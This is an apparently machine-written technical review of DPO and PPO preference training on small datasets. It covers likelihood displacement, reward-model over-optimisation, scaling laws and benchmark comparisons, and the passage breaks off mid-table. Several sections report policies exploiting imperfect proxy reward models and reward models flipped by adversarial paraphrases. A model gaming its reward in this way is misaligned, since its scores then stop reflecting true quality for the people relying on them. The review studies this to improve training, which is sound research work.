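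PPO relies on a reward model's estimates for unseen answers. Zeng and colleagues point out that preference data do not in general determine a unique reward function. Xu and colleagues concede this and illustrate it with a simulation of eight prompts and eight answers, with preference data for only some comparisons. Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to certain answers outside the data, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the same flawed reward model, but the KL penalty kept these answers rare. Xu and colleagues then tested the argument on full-sized language models.

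### When β stops restraining the policy

A developer can raise β to limit drift, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this can fail. Suppose many people judge the same pair and 80% prefer the first answer. The average DPO loss is then lowest when the margin inside σ equals log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. To reach that margin, the policy has to multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 4^(1/β), which is 4 at β = 1, 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1, so a higher β does reduce drift in this case. If everyone prefers the first answer, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes, so the best policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero at every value of β.

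When only one person judges a pair, the preference always looks unanimous, even if only 80% of people would prefer one response over the other. Three independent judges would still all agree on such a pair 52% of the time.

Large datasets also usually have one label per pair, but they contain many similar pairs with conflicting labels. A network that can't fit all of these labels learns a compromise, much as it would from an 80% vote. The clinic's 1,300 messages contain fewer such conflicts, and a model with billions of weights can memorise the whole set. Repeated passes over a small dataset also let the margins keep growing.

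Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on three answers, a, b and c, without a language model. The data had one judgement for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always giving answer a, at every β they tried and with almost no variation across ten seeds. In principle the same problem affects reward models, whose scores should also grow without limit on such data. The researchers observe that reward models underfit in practice, partly because developers regularise them, and that the resulting finite scores keep the KL penalty effective in PPO. Stopping DPO early has a similar effect.

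The argument describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. Over a limited number of steps, a higher β still keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trained language models on number puzzles, found that DPO needed a larger β to be stable and to overfit less on puzzles like those in the training set. On puzzles of a different kind, DPO did no better than the SFT model, even at the best β.

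The form of the labels doesn't explain everything either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO on HH-RLHF, a general dialogue dataset, significantly lowered scores on a commonsense test and two mathematics tests, and attributes this to a failure of the KL restraint. But the scores also fell under IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to give each margin a finite target even when the labels are unanimous. A more likely cause is that neither loss has a term for mathematics prompts. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that IPO also has infinitely many solutions when the data leave out some possible answers.

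### Why chosen answers can lose probability

Likelihood displacement is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If β = 0.1 and both log-probabilities start at −20, a fall to −23 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one gives a margin of 0.7, even though the chosen answer is now 20 times less likely than before.

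The gradient shows how this happens. Let g⁺ be the direction in which a change to the model's weights most quickly raises the chosen answer's log-probability, and g⁻ the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to these quantities:

- chosen answer: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻
- rejected answer: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²
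- gap between them: |g⁺ − g⁻|²

The gap can only grow, but the chosen answer's log-probability still falls if the overlap g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². For example, if g⁺ and g⁻ point in the same direction but g⁻ is three times as long, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −2 units and the rejected one's by −6, so the gap widens by 4. Some overlap is normal because both answers respond to the same prompt and usually share vocabulary and format.

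In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced likelihood displacement in about the simplest possible setting. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using a single prompt per run. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. SFT had already made the chosen token likely, but DPO made it less likely in every run. The largest fall in its probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

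| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |

Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Razin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. A DPO step makes tokens more likely if their vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction removes much of that shared meaning, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes".

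For longer answers, they derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen answer, and S⁻ the sum for the rejected answer. The score is S⁺·S⁻ − |S⁺|², which has the same form as the condition on the gradients. To test it, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each from a different part of the score range. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. A developer therefore has to run the model on the pairs to identify the risky ones, because the similarity of the texts themselves isn't a reliable guide.

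Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from a narrow dataset meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT each generated two answers to every prompt, and labels from a judge model favoured refusals over compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model's scores determined which was preferred. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. They did not fall when the models were trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

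### What happens when the rejected answer is already unlikely

The overlap between answers is one route to displacement. Two other analyses look at what happens as the rejected answer becomes rare.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, name three effects of DPO: the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that answer, and probability disperses to unseen answers. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen answer, π(y⁺), and the rejected answer, π(y⁻), and find that the gradient for the rejected answer is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the gradient for the chosen one. If the chosen answer has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, this factor is 500. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's gradient vanishes.

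This derivation is correct, but it does not mean that the updates to the weights explode. Training adjusts the weights, which determine scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The exploding factor arises because a small change in the log of a tiny probability corresponds to a much smaller change in the probability itself.

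Yan and colleagues also ran a simulation with four prompts and ten answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers first gained probability and later lost it, while the unseen answers gained. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected answers both started out fairly likely, as on-policy answers would. They then trained two Baichuan2 models on a narrow dataset of mathematics problems, with 5,826 pairs in the on-policy version, and used GPT-4 to mark the solutions. The 13-billion-parameter model earned full marks on 32.2% of the test problems before DPO, 37.1% after on-policy DPO and 26.8% after off-policy DPO. For the 33-billion-parameter model the figures were 44.5%, 47.5% and 46.6%, so off-policy DPO did not lower its score. The off-policy rejected answers also came from a different and weaker model, so the two versions of the dataset differed in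 more than the answers' starting probability.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain more convincingly where the probability goes, through what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last, the rejected token. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. After one large step, the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens have lost probability although their scores rose. Ren and Sutherland prove that such a step always lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. They describe the losses among the remaining tokens as a trend, which is stronger when the distribution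 is more concentrated and when the rejected token was already less likely.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. At a position where the preceding text is the same in both answers, the side effects of the two pushes on all other tokens' scores cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, each push applies to a different context, so the side effects no longer cancel and the squeeze can affect the whole rest of the rejected answer.

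Ren and Sutherland checked this on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 random pairs from each of two general datasets, so their data were small but broad. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all lost probability, while the average log-probability of the model's most probable tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Such a concentrated policy is more likely to repeat phrases. They also tried including the rejected answers in SFT, so that these were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The most probable tokens then gained probability more slowly and the other answers lost less, as the theory predicts.

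Ren and Sutherland, as well as Yan and colleagues, see their results as a reason to prefer on-policy pairs, whose rejected answers start out likely. But Razin and colleagues' refusal data were also on-policy. Two answers sampled from the same model are likely to resemble each other, so on-policy data may reduce the squeeze but increase the overlap between chosen and rejected answers.

### When displacement is harmless

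A fall in the chosen answer's probability does no harm if the probability moves to equally good answers. For example, Llama's switch from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless for a human reader. Even a model that writes excellent replies to patients gives any particular 300-word reply an extremely low probability. If another model wrote the chosen reply, the policy may learn its content and express it in other words. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, and infer that displacement is frequently benign in that setting.

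When only a few answers are acceptable, probability that leaves the preferred answer is less likely to move to another acceptable one. If the clinic's model has to output one of three urgency labels, any probability that leaves the correct label goes to a wrong label or to something another program can't read. Refusals are similar, because most alternatives to refusing a dangerous request comply with it.

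The length of training also matters. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on summaries of Reddit posts, a dataset that was narrow but not small, at a low β of 0.01. Chosen summaries were already losing probability in the first epoch, and 99.6% of those that fell then kept falling in each of the next three. The trained model's win rate against the original was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. After the first epoch, its summaries were therefore about as good as the original's despite the displacement. Quality later declined as displacement continued, though over-optimisation could have caused the decline by other means. A fall in the chosen answers' log-probability is therefore a useful warning, but the policy's generated text has to be evaluated to find out whether quality has suffered.

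### From proofs and toy models to large models

The results about which policies minimise the DPO loss follow from the formula alone, so they apply to a model of any size. They show which policies the loss permits, but not how often training reaches them. Simulations do follow the training process, but under conditions that make extreme outcomes more likely. Yan and colleagues trained their simulated model for 2,000 epochs on the same few answers, whereas DPO on a language model often lasts for one epoch. They acknowledge that the effects are weaker and harder to see in real models.

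The largest difference is that a language model uses the same weights for all answers. Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient step leaves unjudged answers unchanged, on the idealised assumption that training can adjust every answer independently. When they trained a language model on one pair, the probabilities of most other answers barely changed, but one answer that resembled the chosen one became noticeably more likely. With many pairs, the updates interfered with one another and many chosen answers became less likely. Generalisation through shared weights determines much of what the loss leaves open, but it also spreads mistakes.

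Theories that make a measurable prediction about real models deserve the most weight. Razin and colleagues derived their score by treating a model's internal vectors as freely adjustable, which they are not, yet it ranked the sets of pairs correctly in all three models they tested. The squeezing effect passed a comparable test on small models. Both theories describe what happens to other answers to the prompts in the dataset. For prompts outside it, the size of any forgetting depends on how far changes spread through the shared weights, which none of these proofs quantifies.

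## Experiments with a simulated labeller: reward models and PPO trained on few comparisons

Over-optimisation is hard to study because every policy needs two measurements, its score under the learned reward and its true quality, and the second normally has to come from people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected both in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained reward models on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, a narrow but not small dataset, and then ran PPO with a range of KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Policies that had moved a little way from the SFT model wrote better summaries. As policies moved further from it, labellers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

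The same team trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, training on 8,000 comparisons instead of 64,000 lowers accuracy by only about 3.3 points, which suggests that using less data does fairly little harm within this range. The trend covers no dataset smaller than 8,000, and the full set took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

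### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model, which made the measurements cheap. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had trained this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model on human judgements. The experiment defines true quality as the gold model's score.

1. The policy writes pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model marks the higher-scoring answer in each pair as chosen. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held out.
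2. A smaller "proxy" reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from those labels without seeing the gold scores.
3. The developer optimises a policy against the proxy and tracks the gold score along the way.

The experiments used two optimisers, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. PPO was mostly run without a KL penalty. With both optimisers, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

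Two short formulas fit the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to each proxy. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) The gain in gold score is

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d.

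With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. If a worse proxy doubles b, the peak comes at only about 6 answers and the largest possible gain halves. The peak for reinforcement learning is even more sensitive because it depends exponentially on a/b. When that ratio drops from 3 to 2, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 2.7.

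Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different faults in the proxy. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, and each point of proxy gain brings half a point of real gain. This slows progress but can never make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to such systematic errors, which poor coverage produces.

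In these runs, the KL penalty did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given divergence from its starting point, so raising the penalty worked like stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's other settings. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

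### How many comparisons a reward model needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gold reward. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup.

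They also checked whether the small datasets had merely given the proxy too few training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

Specialist datasets often fall near this threshold, and the clinic's 1,300 messages are below it. *GFRIEND* (2025), which built a medical preference dataset to imitate a field with little data, used 3,000 pairs for training and 500 for validation. A reward model for the clinic may still work. Gao and colleagues' proxies had to learn what makes a good answer to almost any instruction, and a single criterion such as urgency is probably easier to learn. Their base models were also from the GPT-3 generation.

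The choice of pairs also affects how many are needed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) used a modern reward model as the labeller and trained only a linear output layer on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each pair consisted of the best of N answers and a random one of the rest. A set of 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. With several other base models, results on small sets were also more variable.

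For human labellers, the saving is smaller than it looks. Finding the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament takes 15 pairwise comparisons. The paper gives the number as log₂ N, or 4 for N = 16, which is the number of rounds. A labeller who can only compare two answers at a time would make 30,720 judgements to produce the 2,048 pairs, against 8,192 for the larger set. The method saves work when a person can pick out the best of 16 at a glance, which may be true of images but is unlikely to be true of replies to patients.

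### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the size of the dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the achievable gain itself. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning treats optimisation as choosing the best answer from a set. If answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m independent answers is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels cannot be used to find anything better than the best of those. A policy whose divergence from the reference model is at most K also cannot raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). The tighter limit applies, so once K passes log M, moving further from the reference model adds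 no true quality and risks over-optimisation.

Each additional comparison therefore adds less than the one before. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,300 to 130,000 raises log M only from 7.2 to 11.8. These values are upper bounds, because the full formula also reduces M by a factor that reflects how little one can learn about answers to one prompt from comparisons on another.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen 3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They made 300 pairs for each of 1,000 varied prompts from a public chat site, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly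 different from √(log M). With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

The revised rule departs from Gao and colleagues in two ways. Their formulas describe the whole rise and fall for a given proxy, whereas the revised rule describes only the ceiling, and a developer without a gold model would not know when the policy had reached it. The revised rule also has no threshold. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, and the fitted curve shows no obvious flat stretch below 2,000, although a short one could go undetected in a fit of this quality.

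That does not settle the question for small specialist datasets. Aouad and colleagues varied M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their 600 comparisons came from two prompts, whereas the clinic has one comparison on each of 1,300 messages. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They tested only best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the result of ideal KL-penalised training, so their results do not reflect the difficulties of PPO itself.

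### DPO-type methods decline too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches a set value. GPT-4, rather than a gold model, judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

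Under all three losses, the win rate rose, peaked and then declined as the model diverged further from the reference model. The runs least constrained by β peaked after about a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. A quarter of this dataset is more than ten thousand pairs, so this result doesn't show how many epochs suit a dataset of 1,300. It does mean that one epoch is not a safe default, and that developers should save checkpoints within an epoch.

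Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold score, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data do not favour either formula.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model it showed little or none. Model size also mattered, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more closely with answer length. Penalising length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

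Within each model size, the usual training statistics, loss and implicit-reward accuracy, had no discernible relationship with win rate. The chosen answers began to lose probability while the win rate was still improving, so displacement was harmless at first here too.

These results weaken the explanation that over-optimisation happens because PPO keeps generating new answers and finds ones the reward model scores wrongly. DPO generates no answers during training, yet its performance declines in the same way. For DPO, a more likely cause is that the loss only loosely constrains the probabilities of answers outside the dataset.

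### Where PPO breaks down on small data

PPO can also fail when the reward is accurate, because poor predictions from the value function give credit to the wrong tokens. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, traced one source of poor predictions. The value function learns by reducing the squared gap between its prediction and the score an answer actually receives. The expected squared size of its gradient is proportional to

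(prediction error)² + variance of the scores for that prompt.

As the predictions improve, the first term shrinks and the second remains. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. Once both predictions are right on average, the gradients are only noise, and the squared gradients from the first prompt are still 100 times as large as those from the second. With only a few prompts in each batch, this noise does not average out.

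In their main test, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on only 200 problems, all of them in programming. A program scored each solution, rather than a learned reward model. Training with plain PPO collapsed repeatedly. Leaving answers that hit the length limit out of both policy and value training, a common precaution, made matters worse. This was less visible because the average score of the finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

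The remedy was to keep unfinished answers in the value function's training, divide each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of its scores, and use somewhat smaller batches for the value function. In a small test, none of the three runs with these changes collapsed, while two of the three runs with the strongest alternative did. *DVPO* (2025) describes the same chain of causes for noisy rewards, which make the value function's targets vary and therefore its gradients too. Stiennon and colleagues had already given the value function its own network, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training.

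Very small models add further problems. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters with three text collections, and identified three failures:

- Some software silently froze the LoRA weights. Training ran to the end and the policy never changed, which could pass for stability.
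- A low-precision number format distorted the ratio of new to old probabilities. In this format, called bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A single rounding step in a log-probability of that size changes the ratio by 13%, when PPO's usual clip allows only 20%. In models below 200 million parameters, some ratios exceeded a million.
- A few extreme rewards produced advantages so large that the policy collapsed into incoherent text.

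They merged the earlier LoRA weights into the model, attached new ones, and switched to a more precise numerical format. They also rescaled the rewards in each batch and clipped extreme values, skipped batches with very large ratios, and restored the previous weights after a numerical error. All 15 combinations of model and text then completed training. Xu and colleagues' PPO experiments on larger models also suggest that batch size and advantage normalisation matter.

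However, only three of the 15 policies scored significantly higher than their SFT starting point, and one scored significantly lower. Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a fluent starting model, with a perplexity below 20, meaning that it is on average less uncertain about the next token than if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. No model above that threshold gained appreciably. Of the eight below it, five gained and three stayed flat or fell, so fluency alone was not enough. A more serious problem is that the scores came from the reward model the policy had trained against, so over-optimisation would also raise them.

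### Reward models that flip on a paraphrase

A policy can exploit a reward model more easily if small changes in wording affect its scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured this sensitivity. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, found the words that most influenced its scores, and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. In a second test, they added stock phrases, such as a warning after the better answer and an assurance of safety after the worse one.

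| Reward model | Correct at first, harmlessness pairs | Flipped by paraphrase, harmlessness | Flipped by paraphrase, truthfulness | Flipped by stock phrases, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 64.1% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Deliberately poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 26.6% |

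These are worst-case rates, because the procedure searched for wording that would cause a flip, and an ordinary paraphrase would cause one less often. But PPO also searches, by trying out wording and repeating whatever scores well. The stock phrases are a doubtful test of stability, since a warning that an answer may be misleading is arguably part of its content. The two Skywork models were among the best available and were trained on far more data than a small organisation could collect, so a reward model trained on a few thousand pairs is unlikely to be more stable. A correction trained on the reward model's internal features restored the right order in only 21% to 65% of the harmlessness pairs that paraphrasing had flipped.

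### What a simulated labeller leaves out

A gold model always gives the same pair the same label, whereas human labellers often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues' carefully trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues imitated such noise by drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the gap in gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels, and the fit became only slightly looser. But unlike random errors around a single score, lasting differences between physicians do not average out as data accumulate, and a reward model trained on 1,300 pairs may learn one physician's habits as if they were everyone's.

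Disagreement between labellers can also be informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on human comparisons and signals of preference strength. The version that used agreement between labellers as the signal matched the standard reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. Experiments that record only which answer won cannot use such signals.

Gao and colleagues give as their main limitation that their setup also omits cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, which a policy can learn to exploit. These cases cannot arise with a gold model because its labels define true quality. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, particularly when they have the same architecture, which would make the proxy look more reliable than it would if compared with human judgements.

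These experiments also do not involve a change of field. Gao and colleagues used broad prompts throughout, and a gold score for general quality does not show which earlier abilities a policy has lost. Stiennon and colleagues did test a shift by applying their Reddit-trained reward models to summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%), while the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with them 62.4% of the time. But both tasks were summaries of everyday English prose, and the shift would be much larger for a clinic that relied on a reward model trained on general chat.

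## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO on the same data

DPO and PPO don't learn from quite the same information even when they are given the same preference pairs, because PPO also learns from new answers scored by its reward model. Developers can use extra prompts or a larger reward model in PPO, but not in ordinary DPO. Published comparisons differ in how much of this extra help they give PPO and in how carefully they tune each method.

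### Safety and programming in 2024

Xu and colleagues reported the widest gap between PPO and DPO, on models that are now several generations old. Their safety test used SafeRLHF, a narrow but not small dataset of more than 30,000 pairs labeled separately for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful answer as chosen when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with supervised training on general instructions, answered safely 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO to only 55.4%.

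Much of the gap came from a mismatch between the starting model and the data. When the starting model first had supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers, which train the policy to favour the less dangerous one, raised this to 80.8%. Removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. In an iterative version, the policy generated new answers, a reward model labelled them, and DPO started again from the latest policy. This version reached 99.9% by the third round, though PPO's answers were still far more helpful. Xu and colleagues took these results as support for their theorem that the DPO loss permits policies that favour answers outside the data. The two methods were closer on the broader HH-RLHF dialogue data, where PPO's answer won 42% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's won 30%,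 and the rest were ties.

The most striking result comes from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch of DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments of code. But PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The result is therefore little evidence of how PPO would perform with a reward model trained on a few thousand judgements. It is still evidence against DPO, because the iterative version solved only 3.2%.

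PPO also failed at first. The table shows the results as Xu and colleagues added one change at a time. The APPS columns give the share of programming problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts. The dialogue column gives a 7-billion-parameter model's score from a reward model not used in training.

| Version | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) |
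|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

Normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so a batch with unusual rewards can't cause an outsized update. This matters when the reward is 10 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. On dialogue, with a learned reward model, plain PPO already did well and the changes added little. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, which lets the policy move further from the original model. This helped on programming, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether it weakened other abilities, so a developer worried about forgetting has reason to be wary of it.

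### Broad data, skill by skill

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested more abilities. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter assistant based on Llama 2, on five datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. For each dataset, they trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same pairs, and PPO used the same prompts. They measured six skills with eleven benchmarks. The table shows three of those skills and the overall average.

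| Training data | Coding, DPO / PPO | Safety, DPO / PPO | Truthfulness, DPO / PPO | Average, DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | 42.4 / 46.4 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.9 / 46.4 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.2 / 45.9 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 / 45.6 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
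| UltraFeedback | 45.9 / 47.7 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 61.0 / 62.2 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. On StackExchange, which consists of answers from question-and-answer sites, PPO improved on the starting model by half a point, while DPO did not improve on it. However, DPO reached 57.8 when trained on 500,000 StackExchange pairs.

Forgetting is easier to see in the scores for individual skills. DPO lowered the coding score on three of the five datasets, by six points on Nectar, while PPO never lowered it. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model much less safe, DPO more so than PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who supplied those judgements tend to prefer more toxic answers. PPO made the model less truthful than DPO did on four datasets, and less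 truthful than the starting model on StackExchange and Chatbot Arena.

PPO can also degrade instruction-following if it runs too long. When Ivison and colleagues extended their best run to three epochs, the model-judged win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but accuracy on IFEval fell after about half an epoch and accuracy on GSM8K fell after about one. Tracking only the win rate would have missed these declines.

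A newer comparison, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference between DPO and PPO. It used LoRA to train three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback. This is close to what a small organisation would do, except that the data were broad and large. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, DPO changed the three models' scores by −0.14, +0.12 and +0.04, and PPO changed them by +0.10, −0.10 and +0.02. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference model, did far worse, cutting the Llama model's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 5.41.

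### Training in one field and testing in another

Karouzos and colleagues tested preference-trained models outside their training domain. In the main test, models learned to summarise Reddit posts from 92,000 human preference pairs, then summarised news articles. In another, they learned from preferences between answers on an engineering forum, then answered cooking questions. The base models Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B were each trained for one epoch with LoRA. GPT-5 nano compared each output with a human-written one, so a win rate of 50% means parity with the human text.

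The table gives Llama's results on summaries. Diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between 16 summaries of the same news article. The last two columns come from separate runs in which a larger model supplied the training data.

| Method | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Diversity | News win rate, pseudo-labelled data | Diversity, pseudo-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
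| Base model | 45.0% | 16.0% | | | |
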